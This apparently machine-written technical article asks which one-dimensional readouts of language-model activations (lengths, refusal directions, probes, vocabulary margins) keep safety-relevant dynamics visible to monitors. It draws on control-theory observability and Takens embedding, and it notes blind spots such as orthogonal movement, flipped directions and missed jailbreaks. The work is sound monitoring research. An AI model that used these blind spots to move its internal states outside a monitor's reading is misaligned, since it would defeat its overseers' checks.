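# Which one-dimensional readouts of a model's activations preserve safety-relevant dynamics

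## What is an activation trajectory, and what does it mean to reduce it to one number?

An activation trajectory is the sequence of activations that a language model produces as it works through its layers, a text or a conversation. Each activation is a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, that the model holds at one layer and one position in the text. Developers have begun to read activations while a model is in use, because activations can contain signs of a harmful request or answer before the answer is complete. A monitor is a procedure that raises an alarm based on these readings. Many monitors reduce the activation to one number at each step and compare it with a threshold. This discards nearly everything in the vector, and the choice of number determines which changes inside the model can set off the alarm.

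### From tokens to vectors

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The description that much later work relies on comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

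h(t, ℓ+1) = h(t, ℓ) + f(t, ℓ)

Here h(t, ℓ) is the activation at token position t and layer ℓ, and f(t, ℓ) is what the layer adds. The activation at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The attention part of each layer brings in information from the activations at earlier positions, and the other part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses the logits to choose the next token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

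Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, according to *VASAE* (2026). With one activation per layer, each token produces 131,072 numbers, and a thousand-token answer produces about 131 million.

A single entry of an activation means little on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation changes the individual entries but preserves an activation's length and its position along any direction that rotates with the space. This is one reason readouts use lengths and positions along directions.

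*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe models with several parallel residual streams at each position; Motif 3 has four. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability tools assume a single stream. Anyone monitoring such a model must therefore first decide which stream, or which mixture of streams, to treat as h.

### Layers, tokens and turns

A trajectory needs an order, and researchers use at least three.

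A trajectory can follow a single token's vector through the layers. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses the steps of such trajectories, h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ), which are what each layer added to the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this trajectory has about 32 steps and ends before the model produces the next token.

A trajectory can instead follow the activations at one layer along the text, first through the prompt and then through the answer as the model writes it. A monitor meant to stop an answer midway has to track activations along the text. *TrajGuard* (2026), for instance, slides a window over the answer's tokens and calls for a closer check only when the risk inside the window stays above a threshold.

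At the slowest timescale, each step in the trajectory is a turn of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over the tokens of each reply in conversations of up to 15 turns. It then tracked the position of these averages along a direction that separates the model's default assistant persona from other characters.

Activations change through different processes across layers, tokens and turns. Each layer applies a different set of weights. Each token step applies the same weights but adds a new token, and attention can use all the earlier ones. Across turns, someone else writes half of the input. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message predicted the next reply's position on their axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10). The user seems to influence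 the position on that axis more than the model's own last position does.

A direction's meaning can change across layers or across tokens. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the direction separating true from false statements in a model told to be honest with the corresponding direction in a model told to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that a probe missed some jailbreaks (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals) at the prompt's last token but detected them at the tokens of the request itself. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a factuality direction inverted within a few turns for questions about the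 conversation's topic but held steady for generic questions.

None of these is strictly a failure to carry over from one axis to another. But if a readout can change meaning over twenty layers or three turns, a result about layers is weak evidence about turns until someone tests it across turns.

### Four families of readout

A readout is a fixed rule that turns an activation h into one number. The simplest is the length:

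‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

Any activation can be written as h = ‖h‖u, where ‖h‖ is its length and u is a unit vector giving its direction. The norm readout keeps ‖h‖ and discards u, and it needs no training data or labels. The residual stream grows with depth, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes, so raw lengths are comparable only within a layer.

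A projection measures how far the activation reaches along a chosen direction r of length one:

r·h = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + … + r_d h_d

The usual way to find r is a difference of means. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, collected unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording, recorded the activations at a given layer and token position, averaged each group, and subtracted:

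v = mean(h, unsafe) − mean(h, safe),  r = v / ‖v‖

Researchers call r a refusal direction when they build it from harmful and harmless requests and associate it with declining. *COSMIC* (2025) computes a candidate direction at every layer for each of the last five token positions after the user's instruction, which would give 160 candidates in a 32-layer model, and then selects one. Li and colleagues chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal of unsafe prompts while changing the model's behaviour on safe ones as little as possible. For their readings they used the cosine, r·h/‖h‖, which divides out the activation's length, so if an activation grows while its positive projection stays the same, the cosine falls.

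A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. In its linear form the score is

s = σ(w·h + b),  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Since σ only ever rises, a linear probe ranks activations exactly as a plain projection onto w would. What differs is the origin of the direction. A difference of means points from one average to the other, while training tilts w towards whatever separates the labels, accidents of the dataset included.

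Many probes are more elaborate than this. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, call a probe stateless if it scores each token from the current activation alone, and stateful if it also uses earlier ones. Their own probe is stateful and replaces h with the output of a small recurrent network, which reads activations from a chosen set of layers and carries a memory from token to token. The probe outputs one number per token, but its input and memory each contain many numbers.

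The last family goes through the model's vocabulary. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, drew up a list of words typical of compliance and a list typical of refusal, and computed

S(t) = mean logit of compliance words − mean logit of refusal words

once before the answer began and again at each generated token. A positive value means that the compliance words are ahead. They used the logits the model actually produces. Applying the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer gives the same sort of reading from partway through the computation, a technique known as the logit lens.

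S is also close to a projection. Each logit is the dot product of h with one row of the unembedding matrix. If the word lists are fixed and we ignore the normalisation that models apply just before that matrix, S equals c·h, where c is the average compliance row minus the average refusal row. The choice of words therefore sets the direction c. In practice, Park and colleagues average only the ten highest-scoring words on each list, so c shifts somewhat as h changes.

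Projections, linear probes and vocabulary margins therefore each measure an activation's position along one line. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B can move in 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to that line without changing the reading. Length has the same limitation, since an activation can move anywhere on a sphere centered at the origin without changing its length.

### Why monitors settle for one number

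Saving money is a large part of the reason to use probes. Checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), whereas a probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users, though their probe ran on an extra processor. The advantage over a text monitor that re-reads the whole conversation at every message increases as the conversation gets longer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) estimates that the computation such a monitor needs for reading grows with the square of the number of messages.

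Activations are reduced to a single number because an alarm is a yes-or-no decision, and a single number ranks all the cases so that an operator can set a threshold. A single number is also easy to plot. If it is a position along a direction built from two known sets of prompts, a reviewer has some idea of what a rise means. The reviewer can't be sure, because a direction labelled "safety" is the difference between two sets of examples, and the label is a hypothesis about what distinguishes them.

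### Targets, false alarms and AUROC

The target is the property that the monitor is meant to track. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes properties of the input, future behaviour, properties of the finished output, and causal states inside the model. These are easy to confuse. For example, a monitor that perfectly detects prompts asking for malware will raise an alarm on every such request the model refuses, even though the model is not about to write malware.

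Two measures of success recur. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in seven of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Chance gives an AUROC of 50%, and a value near 0% means that the readout separates the cases well but scores the harmless ones higher, as happens when a direction has flipped. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two of the three harmful cases and has a false-positive rate of one in three.

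A monitor with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Gao reports an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that detected none of 38 positive cases when its threshold was set to target a 5% false-alarm rate. Taking repeated readings makes false alarms more likely. If each reading of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent readings have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ chance of at least one, or about 40%. Readings at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real figure will usually be lower, but a monitor that takes a reading at every token still has many chances to raise a false alarm.

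### Two paths, one reading

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the second number, the target, measured how far the model has moved towards complying with a harmful request. Two conversations start from the same point.

| Step | Path A | Path B | Length (both paths) | Projection onto (0, 1), A | Projection onto (0, 1), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
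| 2 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (3, −4) | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | (0, 5) | (0, −5) | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Path A ends in compliance and path B in refusal. A monitor that reads the length gets 5 at every step of both paths, so no threshold can separate them. The projection onto (0, 1) separates them at the second step. Using a projection doesn't guarantee separation, though, because the projection onto (1, 0) gives 5, 4, 3, 0 for both paths.

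Suppose instead that every activation follows the same known rule, a quarter-turn anticlockwise at each step, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x). Two successive readings of x are then enough to recover y. For example, a reading of 4 could come from (4, 3) or (4, −3). One step later, the first has moved to (−3, 4) and the second to (3, 4), so the next reading is −3 or 3, and the original y is minus that reading. A monitor that reads only length gets 5 at every step in both cases, so its history can't distinguish them. History doesn't help with the x readings in the table either, because the two paths there turn in opposite directions and share no rule.

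Control theorists call a system observable if its whole state vector can be recovered from its outputs over time. A monitor rarely needs that much, and here it needs y but not x. So the first question about any readout is whether the target can be recovered from its value at each instant, and if not, whether it can be recovered from the readout's history.

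## When does one measured number reveal a hidden state, or the part of it that matters?

Engineers faced this question decades before anyone monitored a language model. A machine may have dozens of changing quantities but only one gauge, and the engineer wants to know whether its readings over time are enough to work out the others. There is an exact test for linear systems, and a closely related one for cases where only one hidden quantity matters. Both tests have nonlinear versions with weaker guarantees.

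### The rank test

A linear system with no outside input follows

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t)

The state x is a list of n numbers, A is a fixed n-by-n matrix that produces the next state, and C is a single row of weights that turns the state into the reading y. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, used the continuous-time version of these equations. He called a system completely observable if no change of coordinates can split the state into two groups of variables, with the second affecting neither the first nor the output. In one of his examples, a small circuit, the flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor both respond to a voltage source. When the components match in a certain way, the current into the circuit depends on the difference between flux and charge but not on their sum, so an ammeter measuring that current can't detect the changes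 the voltage causes in the sum.

The test for observability comes from writing each reading in terms of the starting state:

y(0) = C x(0),  y(1) = CA x(0),  y(2) = CA² x(0), …

The observability matrix O has rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. The first n readings are O x(0), which gives n equations in n unknowns. These equations have exactly one solution when the rows of O are linearly independent, which means rank(O) = n. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies Ov = 0, and the starting states x(0) and x(0) + v produce the same n readings.

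Readings after the first n add no new equations for the hidden state. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A, so every later reading is a weighted sum of the first n.

Take a system with two variables, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

a′ = 0.9a + 0.2b
b′ = 0.5b

If the sensor measures a, the rows of O are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.2). They are independent, so the rank is 2 and the record of a determines both variables. The recipe for b is a rearrangement of the first equation:

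b = (a′ − 0.9a) / 0.2

Starting from a = 1 and b = 2, the next reading of a is 1.3, and (1.3 − 0.9)/0.2 gives back 2.

If the sensor measures b instead, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The second is half the first, so the rank is 1. Systems that start at a = 1, b = 2 and at a = 7, b = 2 both produce the readings 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Influence runs from b to a but not from a to b, so the readings contain no information about a.

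An engineer who knows the equations could still guess a starting value for a and run the first equation forward, feeding in the measured b. The error in the guess shrinks by a tenth at each step, so about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. Control theorists call such a system detectable. The estimate improves only because the effect of a's starting value fades over time. If the coefficient on a were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the error would grow.

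### Weak coupling and noise

The rank test assumes exact readings. In the example, an error of 0.05 in a′ becomes an error of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 in b. If the coupling from b to a were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same error would become 2.5, which is larger than b's true value of 2. The rank is 2 in both cases, because any nonzero coupling passes the test.

Errors in the model have the same effect. If the true coefficient on a is 0.91 and the engineer uses 0.9, then at a = 10 the prediction of a′ is off by 0.1 and the estimate of b by 0.5, even with a perfect sensor. More readings help a little, but in this system both variables shrink towards zero while the sensor's error stays the same size, so later readings add less and less information.

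So when a system passes the rank test, we also need to measure how much the recovery magnifies errors. One such measure is the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of OᵀO. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (Carroll, 2018) describes it among several ways to rank variables as sensors. For the two-variable system, the ratio is about 0.012 when the coupling is 0.2 and about 0.00012 when the coupling is 0.02.

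### Recovering only the target

Now add a third variable that nothing else touches:

c′ = 0.8c

With a sensor on a, the three rows of O are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.2, 0) and (0.81, 0.28, 0). The last column is all zeros, so the rank is 2 instead of 3 and the system fails Kalman's test. But the recipe for b still works, so the failure doesn't matter if b is the only hidden value needed.

Functional observability is the property that describes this situation. Write the target as z = Fx, where F is a row of weights like C. The record of readings determines z exactly when adding F to the observability matrix leaves the rank unchanged:

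rank [O; F] = rank(O)

*Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives a short proof. Any two states that fit the same record differ by a vector v with Ov = 0. The target has the same value in all these states only if Fv = 0 for every such v. This requires F to be a weighted sum of the rows of O, so adding F to O as an extra row doesn't raise its rank.

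The proof also supplies the recipe, since the weights that build F from the rows of O build the target from the readings. For b, F is (0, 1, 0), which equals 5 times the second row minus 4.5 times the first, so

b(t) = 5a(t+1) − 4.5a(t)

The recipe magnifies noise in proportion to those weights, so errors of 0.05 in both readings can add up to an error of 0.475 in b. For the target c, F is (0, 0, 1) and the rank rises to 3, so no recipe exists. None exists for the target b + c either, although b can be recovered on its own.

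When F is the identity matrix, the target is the whole state, and the condition reduces to Kalman's condition for full observability.

Engineers seldom solve these equations directly. They run an observer, a small auxiliary system that uses the readings to move its estimate towards the true value. The rank condition guarantees that some observer for the target exists, but it may have to track extra variables. *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (2026) gives an example with eight variables, two sensors and two targets. The observability matrix has rank 7, so no standard full-state observer exists. There is also no observer that tracks just the two targets, but one of intermediate size recovers both.

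### Paths from target to sensor

Rank calculations become slow and numerically unreliable in large systems. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with two conditions on the system's wiring diagram, where an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first influences the second. First, every target needs a path of arrows to some sensor. Second, no target can belong to a minimal "dilation", a group of variables with too few outlets to keep their effects separate. For instance, if two variables each influence only a third, and neither influences its own next value, a sensor on the third measures only their combined effect. A target that influences its own next value avoids this problem.

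The path requirement is easier to rely on, because a variable with no path to any sensor can't affect a reading, whatever the coefficients are. Sufficiency needs more care. In *Functional Observability, Structural Functional Observability and Optimal Sensor Placement*, Zhang, Fernando and Darouach (2023) redefined structural functional observability and gave a new graph criterion for it. *Generic Diagonalizability, Structural Functional Observability and Output Controllability* (2024) describes the complete criteria for general systems as inevitably intricate, but simpler ones exist when the matrix A is diagonalizable.

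Estimating only a target part of the state can be much easier than estimating all of it. One of Montanari and colleagues' examples has ten variables and two sensors. One variable has no path to either sensor, so the sensors can't determine the full state, but an observer that tracks two quantities recovers the target. In the metabolic networks they analyzed, full observability requires sensors on 8–16% of the metabolites. If only 1% of the metabolites are targets, sensors on about 0.2% are enough.

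They also simulated an attack on a standard test model of a power grid with 118 connection points. The attacker replaces one sensor's data with a copy of a neighbour's, which looks plausible on its own. The defender runs many observers, each built from a different half of the sensors, and compares their estimates of the phase at that sensor's location with the value the sensor transmits. After about a quarter of a second, the mismatch reliably separates attacked from normal operation. In a second application, they infer the infected share of the population in areas with little testing from data in areas with plenty.

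Montanari and colleagues built the grid observers from a linear approximation around one operating point, so a disturbance that pushes the grid to a different equilibrium requires new observers. This restriction matters elsewhere too.

### Unknown inputs

So far nothing has entered the system from outside. A known input does no harm in a linear system, because the engineer can subtract its effect. An unknown one can, depending on where it enters. Suppose an unmeasured disturbance d pushes on a:

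a′ = 0.9a + 0.2b + d

Now a′ − 0.9a equals 0.2b + d, so we cannot separate b from d using a record of a alone, however long the record. If d enters the equation for b instead, a′ − 0.9a still equals 0.2b, and the earlier method still recovers b at every step.

Darouach generalizes functional observability to systems with unknown inputs. The stricter condition requires the target to stay at zero whenever the output does, whatever the unknown input is. In one of his examples, with three state variables and two sensors, an unknown input that decays along with the state keeps both sensors at exactly zero while all three variables are nonzero. The input and the state cancel at one sensor, and the other sensor measures the difference between two equal variables.

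### Nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems the state moves according to dx/dt = f(x), and the reading is y = m(x) for some smooth function m. There is no single matrix to stack. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, used the reading's successive rates of change in place of successive readings. The first is

dy/dt = ∇m(x) · f(x)

where ∇m is the gradient of m, the list of its slopes in each direction. Mathematicians call the right-hand side the Lie derivative of m along f. Repeating the operation gives the second rate of change, the third and so on, each a function of the state. If the gradients of these functions at a given state span all n dimensions, then readings over a short time distinguish that state from its neighbours. When f and m are linear, the gradients are the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, and the test reduces to Kalman's.

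The rotating state from the previous section fails this test when the sensor measures its length. In continuous time, the rotation is dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁. The squared length x₁² + x₂² has gradient (2x₁, 2x₂), and its rate of change is −2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₁ = 0. All higher derivatives are also zero, so the gradients span only one of the two dimensions.

Passing the test guarantees less than in the linear case, because it only ensures that nearby states can be distinguished. Hermann and Krener give the example of a point on a line whose position is moved by an input and measured through cos x and sin x. This system passes the test everywhere, but starting positions 2π apart give identical readings forever. They also note that a system can be observable even if some inputs fail to distinguish two states. In a linear system, if one input distinguishes them, every input does, but in a nonlinear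 system some inputs can stop one variable from affecting another. For example, if a′ = 0.9a + ub, where u is the input, keeping u at zero stops b from affecting a and hides b completely.

The functional version, given in *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (Montanari, Freitas and colleagues, 2023), follows the linear pattern. The readings determine a target z = g(x) in a neighbourhood if adding the gradient of z to the gradients of the reading and its rates of change leaves the dimension of their span unchanged throughout that neighbourhood. This condition is sufficient and, like Hermann and Krener's, local.

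Their main illustration is the Lorenz system, a three-variable model famous for its chaotic, two-winged trajectory:

dx₁/dt = σ(x₂ − x₁)
dx₂/dt = Rx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃
dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − βx₃

With a sensor on x₁, the determinant of the three gradients is −σ²x₁, so the test for the full state fails where x₁ = 0. This happens because x₃ affects x₁ only through the product x₁x₃ in the second equation, which vanishes when x₁ does. The trajectory spends almost no time at exactly zero, but recovering x₃ means dividing by x₁, so recovery becomes difficult well before x₁ reaches zero. When Montanari and colleagues added slight noise to the readings, the error in the reconstructed full state rose sharply each time x₁ came near zero.

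The second variable has no such trouble. Rearranging the first equation gives

x₂ = y + (dy/dt)/σ

which holds everywhere. In the same simulation the error in x₂ stayed bounded, and the factor by which the recipe magnifies noise is constant over the whole trajectory.

Suppose the target is which wing the trajectory is on. The Lorenz equations are unchanged if x₁ and x₂ both flip sign, so every trajectory has a mirror image on the opposite wing with the same x₃. A sensor on x₃ therefore can't distinguish the wings, however long it runs. Yet x₃ passes Hermann and Krener's test at almost every state, because the determinant of the gradients, 2σx₂² − 2(R − x₃)x₁², is nonzero there. The test misses the ambiguity because it only checks whether nearby states can be distinguished, and the mirror image is too far away. A sensor on x₁ fails the full-state test at x₁ = 0 but does much better on this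 target, because x₁ and the recovered x₂ both change sign between mirror images.

Rates of change are hard to compute from noisy samples, so practitioners often use delayed readings instead. Takens's theorem gives conditions under which this substitution works.

### The standard for a monitor

Under the definition behind the functional test, any two states that differ in the target must give the monitor different readings at some point in the time available. Full observability requires this of every pair of states, including pairs that differ only in ways the monitor's operator doesn't care about.

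Recovering a full activation vector from a single readout is nearly hopeless. In the linear case, each reading supplies one equation, so recovering 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,096 readings, and a path through 32 layers supplies only 32. Determining just the part of the state that matters can take only one or two readings, so it makes little sense to reject a readout because it fails to determine the full state.

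Passing the full test also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. The two-variable system with a coupling of 0.02 is completely observable, but its estimate of b is useless at the stated noise. An operator needs to know how large the error in the target will be compared with the gap between safe and unsafe values. An alarm can tolerate a large error if that gap is larger, and it never needs to separate two states that are both safe.

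The weaker standard requires someone to specify the target. In these examples, F and g are explicit formulas. "Moving towards complying with a harmful request" has no ready-made formula, and if the formula someone writes for it, or the set of labelled examples used instead, is slightly wrong, a readout can pass the test by recovering the wrong quantity.

A readout that recovers one target can also fail to recover another. Montanari and colleagues show this with the Cord system, a chaotic model with a fast and a slow oscillation. A sensor on a variable that mostly follows the fast oscillation recovers the fast phase almost everywhere, but the slow phase poorly over large regions. An operator who had checked that readout only against the fast phase would have no grounds for trusting it to detect slow drift.

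The target should also specify when the estimate is needed. The recipe for b uses the reading at t+1 to find the value at t, so the estimate always arrives one step late. In the power-grid simulation, the observers needed a quarter-second of data to tell an attack from normal operation, and the grid was unprotected while they collected it.

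## When can the history of one number stand in for the whole state?

In the linear examples, two readings were enough to recover a hidden variable because we knew the equations. Floris Takens wanted to learn about systems whose equations are unknown. In the experiment behind his work, fluid fills the gap between two cylinders, the inner cylinder turns, and an instrument records one component of the fluid's velocity at one point. The full state is the velocity everywhere in the gap. In *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (1981), Takens assumed that the motion settles onto a finite-dimensional set of states. He proved that for "generic" systems and instruments, a short list of successive readings identifies the state within that set.

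### Takens's theorem

Write s for the state, φ for the rule that produces the next state, and m for the readout. The delay vector collects 2d + 1 successive readings:

D(s) = (m(s), m(φ(s)), m(φ²(s)), …, m(φ²ᵈ(s)))

φ² means applying the rule twice, and d is the dimension of the set of states. The theorem requires this set to be a compact manifold, which is a smooth, bounded shape such as a circle (d = 1) or the surface of a sphere (d = 2). The rule φ and the readout m must both be smooth, and φ must also have a smooth inverse, so two different states never merge into one. Then, for generic pairs of φ and m, D is an embedding, meaning that different states have different delay vectors and the correspondence is smooth in both directions.

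If D is an embedding, any target that depends on the state is also a function of the delay vector. The theorem doesn't supply that function, so someone has to fit it using cases where the target is known.

The number 2d + 1 comes from counting equations and unknowns. A failure is a pair of different states with the same delay vector. Specifying a pair takes 2d numbers, d for each state, and requiring k readings to agree imposes k equations. With k = 2d + 1 there are more equations than unknowns, so ordinarily no pair satisfies them all. With one reading fewer, isolated failures can remain. For example, a loop (d = 1) drawn in the plane can cross itself like a figure eight, and nudging the loop only moves the crossing, whereas in three dimensions a nudge lifts one strand off the other.

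Robinson (2005) credits Aeyels with the first positive answer to the reconstruction question, also in 1981, but Takens's theorem gives more information and is better known.

For systems that run in continuous time, *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions that the dynamics must satisfy. First, no cycle may have a period of exactly *k* delays, for any whole number *k* up to the number of readings. If we read a cycle exactly once per period, for example, we get the same number every time and can't tell where on the cycle the system is. Second, at any rest state, the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink from one reading to the next must all differ from each other and from 1. One of the counterexamples below shows what goes wrong when two of these factors are equal.

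### What "generic" means

Takens proved that the good pairs of φ and m form an open and dense set. "Open" means a small enough change to a good pair leaves it good, and "dense" means there are good pairs arbitrarily close to any bad one.

This is weaker than it sounds, because an open and dense set can be tiny. For example, we can cover every fraction between 0 and 1 with small open intervals that shrink fast enough for their lengths to add up to less than 0.01. The covered set is open and dense, but a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 misses it more than 99% of the time.

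Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli closed this gap in 1991 with a version based on probability. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018), in *A Probabilistic Takens Theorem*, state it as follows. Take any readout m that doesn't change too abruptly, and add a polynomial with randomly chosen coefficients:

m(s) + α₁p₁(s) + α₂p₂(s) + …

where the p's are a basis for the polynomials of degree up to 2k. For almost every choice of the α's, k successive readings identify the state, provided that k is more than twice the dimension of the set of states and that short cycles don't fill too much of it. Mathematicians call a property prevalent if it holds in this sense, for almost every perturbation of any starting function. The set of states no longer has to be a manifold. It can be a fractal, with its dimension measured by how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover it grows as the balls shrink.

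Barański and colleagues also show that about half as many readings are enough if we ignore a set of states with probability zero. Once we fix one state, it takes only d numbers to specify another that might be confused with it, so any k greater than d is enough. For example, the figure eight in the plane is ambiguous only at its crossing, and a randomly chosen point almost never lands there.

Neither version guarantees that a hand-picked readout will work, because the set of exceptions can include that readout even if the set has probability zero. Barański and colleagues point out that a given observable may fail, as a constant one does, so the theorem has to assume that the experimenter can perturb it. People also tend to pick simple readouts, such as one coordinate, a length or a weighted sum, and these often have the symmetries that cause failures.

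### The Lorenz system read through z

The Lorenz system from the previous section is the standard example of a symmetry that makes a readout fail. Writing x, y and z for x₁, x₂ and x₃, flipping the signs of x and y turns any solution into its mirror image, which has the same z at every moment but is on the opposite lobe. At the usual settings (σ = 10, R = 28, β = 8/3), the two lobes surround rest states at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). Because z stays at 27 in both rest states, a sensor on z can't distinguish them, however many delayed readings are added.

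Any other readout that is unchanged when x and y both flip sign has the same defect, including xy, x² + y² and the length √(x² + y² + z²).

The theorem still holds, because a slight perturbation of z distinguishes mirror-image states, but this helps little in practice. If we read z + 0.001x instead, the readings of two mirror-image states differ by 0.002|x|. Since x stays within about ±20, that difference is at most about 0.04 on a reading that ranges over more than 40 units, so even slight noise would hide it.

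For some targets, z is a good readout. The third Lorenz equation, dz/dt = xy − βz, gives xy = dz/dt + βz, so z's history determines the product xy everywhere. But it doesn't determine the sign of x, which a monitor needs to identify the lobe.

### A system that no linear readout resolves

The second counterexample, from Barański and colleagues, involves no chaos at all. The states are the points of a disc of radius 1, and at each step every point moves straight towards the center:

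φ(s) = as, with 0 < a < 1

A linear readout is m(s) = v·s for some fixed vector v. Its successive readings are

v·s, a(v·s), a²(v·s), …

Each reading is a known multiple of the first, so the whole history gives only the state's position along v. Points on a line perpendicular to v share the same history. For a = 0.5 and a readout of the first coordinate, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.4) both produce 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on. No choice of v avoids this. Ignoring unlikely states doesn't help either, because for the history to identify the state, the remaining set could contain at most one point from each of these lines, and such a set has zero area.

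A curved readout works. Take m(s) = s₁ + s₂³. The first term shrinks by a factor of a at each step and the second by a³, so two readings r₀ and r₁ separate them:

s₂³ = (a r₀ − r₁) / (a − a³)

From (0.3, 0.4), the readings are 0.364 and 0.158. The formula gives 0.024/0.375 = 0.064, which is 0.4³. From (0.3, −0.4), they are 0.236 and 0.142, and the formula gives −0.064.

This is why the random perturbation in Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli's theorem has to include higher-degree polynomials. Refusal directions and linear probes are linear readouts, so the theorem's result for almost every readout doesn't imply the same result for almost every direction.

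The example does depend on a coincidence, since both coordinates shrink at exactly the same rate. Takens's condition on rest states excludes this case. If the factors were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the readout s₁ + s₂ would pass the rank test. Near-coincidences are still a problem, though. With factors of 0.5 and 0.49,

s₂ = (0.5r₀ − r₁) / 0.01

and an error of 0.001 in r₁ becomes an error of 0.1 in s₂.

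### Grading the candidates

The theorems don't certify any particular readout, so researchers have looked for ways to grade readouts. Kalman's test gives a yes or no, but in 1975 Friedland proposed a continuous measure for linear systems, and from 1998 Letellier, Aguirre and others adapted it to nonlinear ones (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, *Observability and Synchronization of Neuron Models*, 2017). Their coefficient δ is the smallest eigenvalue of OᵀO divided by the largest, the ratio from the previous section that measures how badly a recovery magnifies errors. In a nonlinear system O varies from state to state, so δ does too, and researchers average it along a trajectory. A value near zero means that some direction of change barely affects the readings. Because δ also depends on the units of each variable, Aguirre and colleagues warn against using it to compare different systems.

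Shaa and Guet (2026), in *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series*, computed δ for 12 readouts of the Lorenz system at 50,000 points of a trajectory. They looked for a readout whose δ had a median at least ten times that of x and varied little along the trajectory, but found none. The best was z, with a median about five times that of x. In the Rössler system, another three-variable chaotic model, δ depends heavily on the readout. It is 0.14 at every point for y, but its median for z is about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

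Two other methods grade the Lorenz variables differently. The symbolic coefficient depends on how many factors in the determinant of O are constant and how many vary with the state. For x, the determinant −σ²x has two constant factors and one varying factor, which gives a score of 2/3 + 1/9 = 0.78. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (Gonzalez, Lainscsek and Sejnowski, 2020) uses only the data. It predicts the reading's rate of change with a three-term formula in two delayed readings, and treats a smaller error as a sign of better observability.

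| Variable | Median δ (higher is better) | Symbolic coefficient (higher is better) | Error of the three-term formula (lower is better) | History identifies the lobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.78 | 0.020 | yes |
| y | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.36 | 0.039 | yes |
| z | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 0.071 | no |

The variable with the best median δ is the only one of the three that can't be used to identify the lobe. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that this can happen because observability is a local property, whereas symmetry is global. Like Hermann and Krener's test, δ compares a state only with its close neighbours, so it doesn't account for the mirror image on the other lobe. Six of Shaa and Guet's 12 readouts are unchanged by the flip, and their δ values don't distinguish them from the other six.

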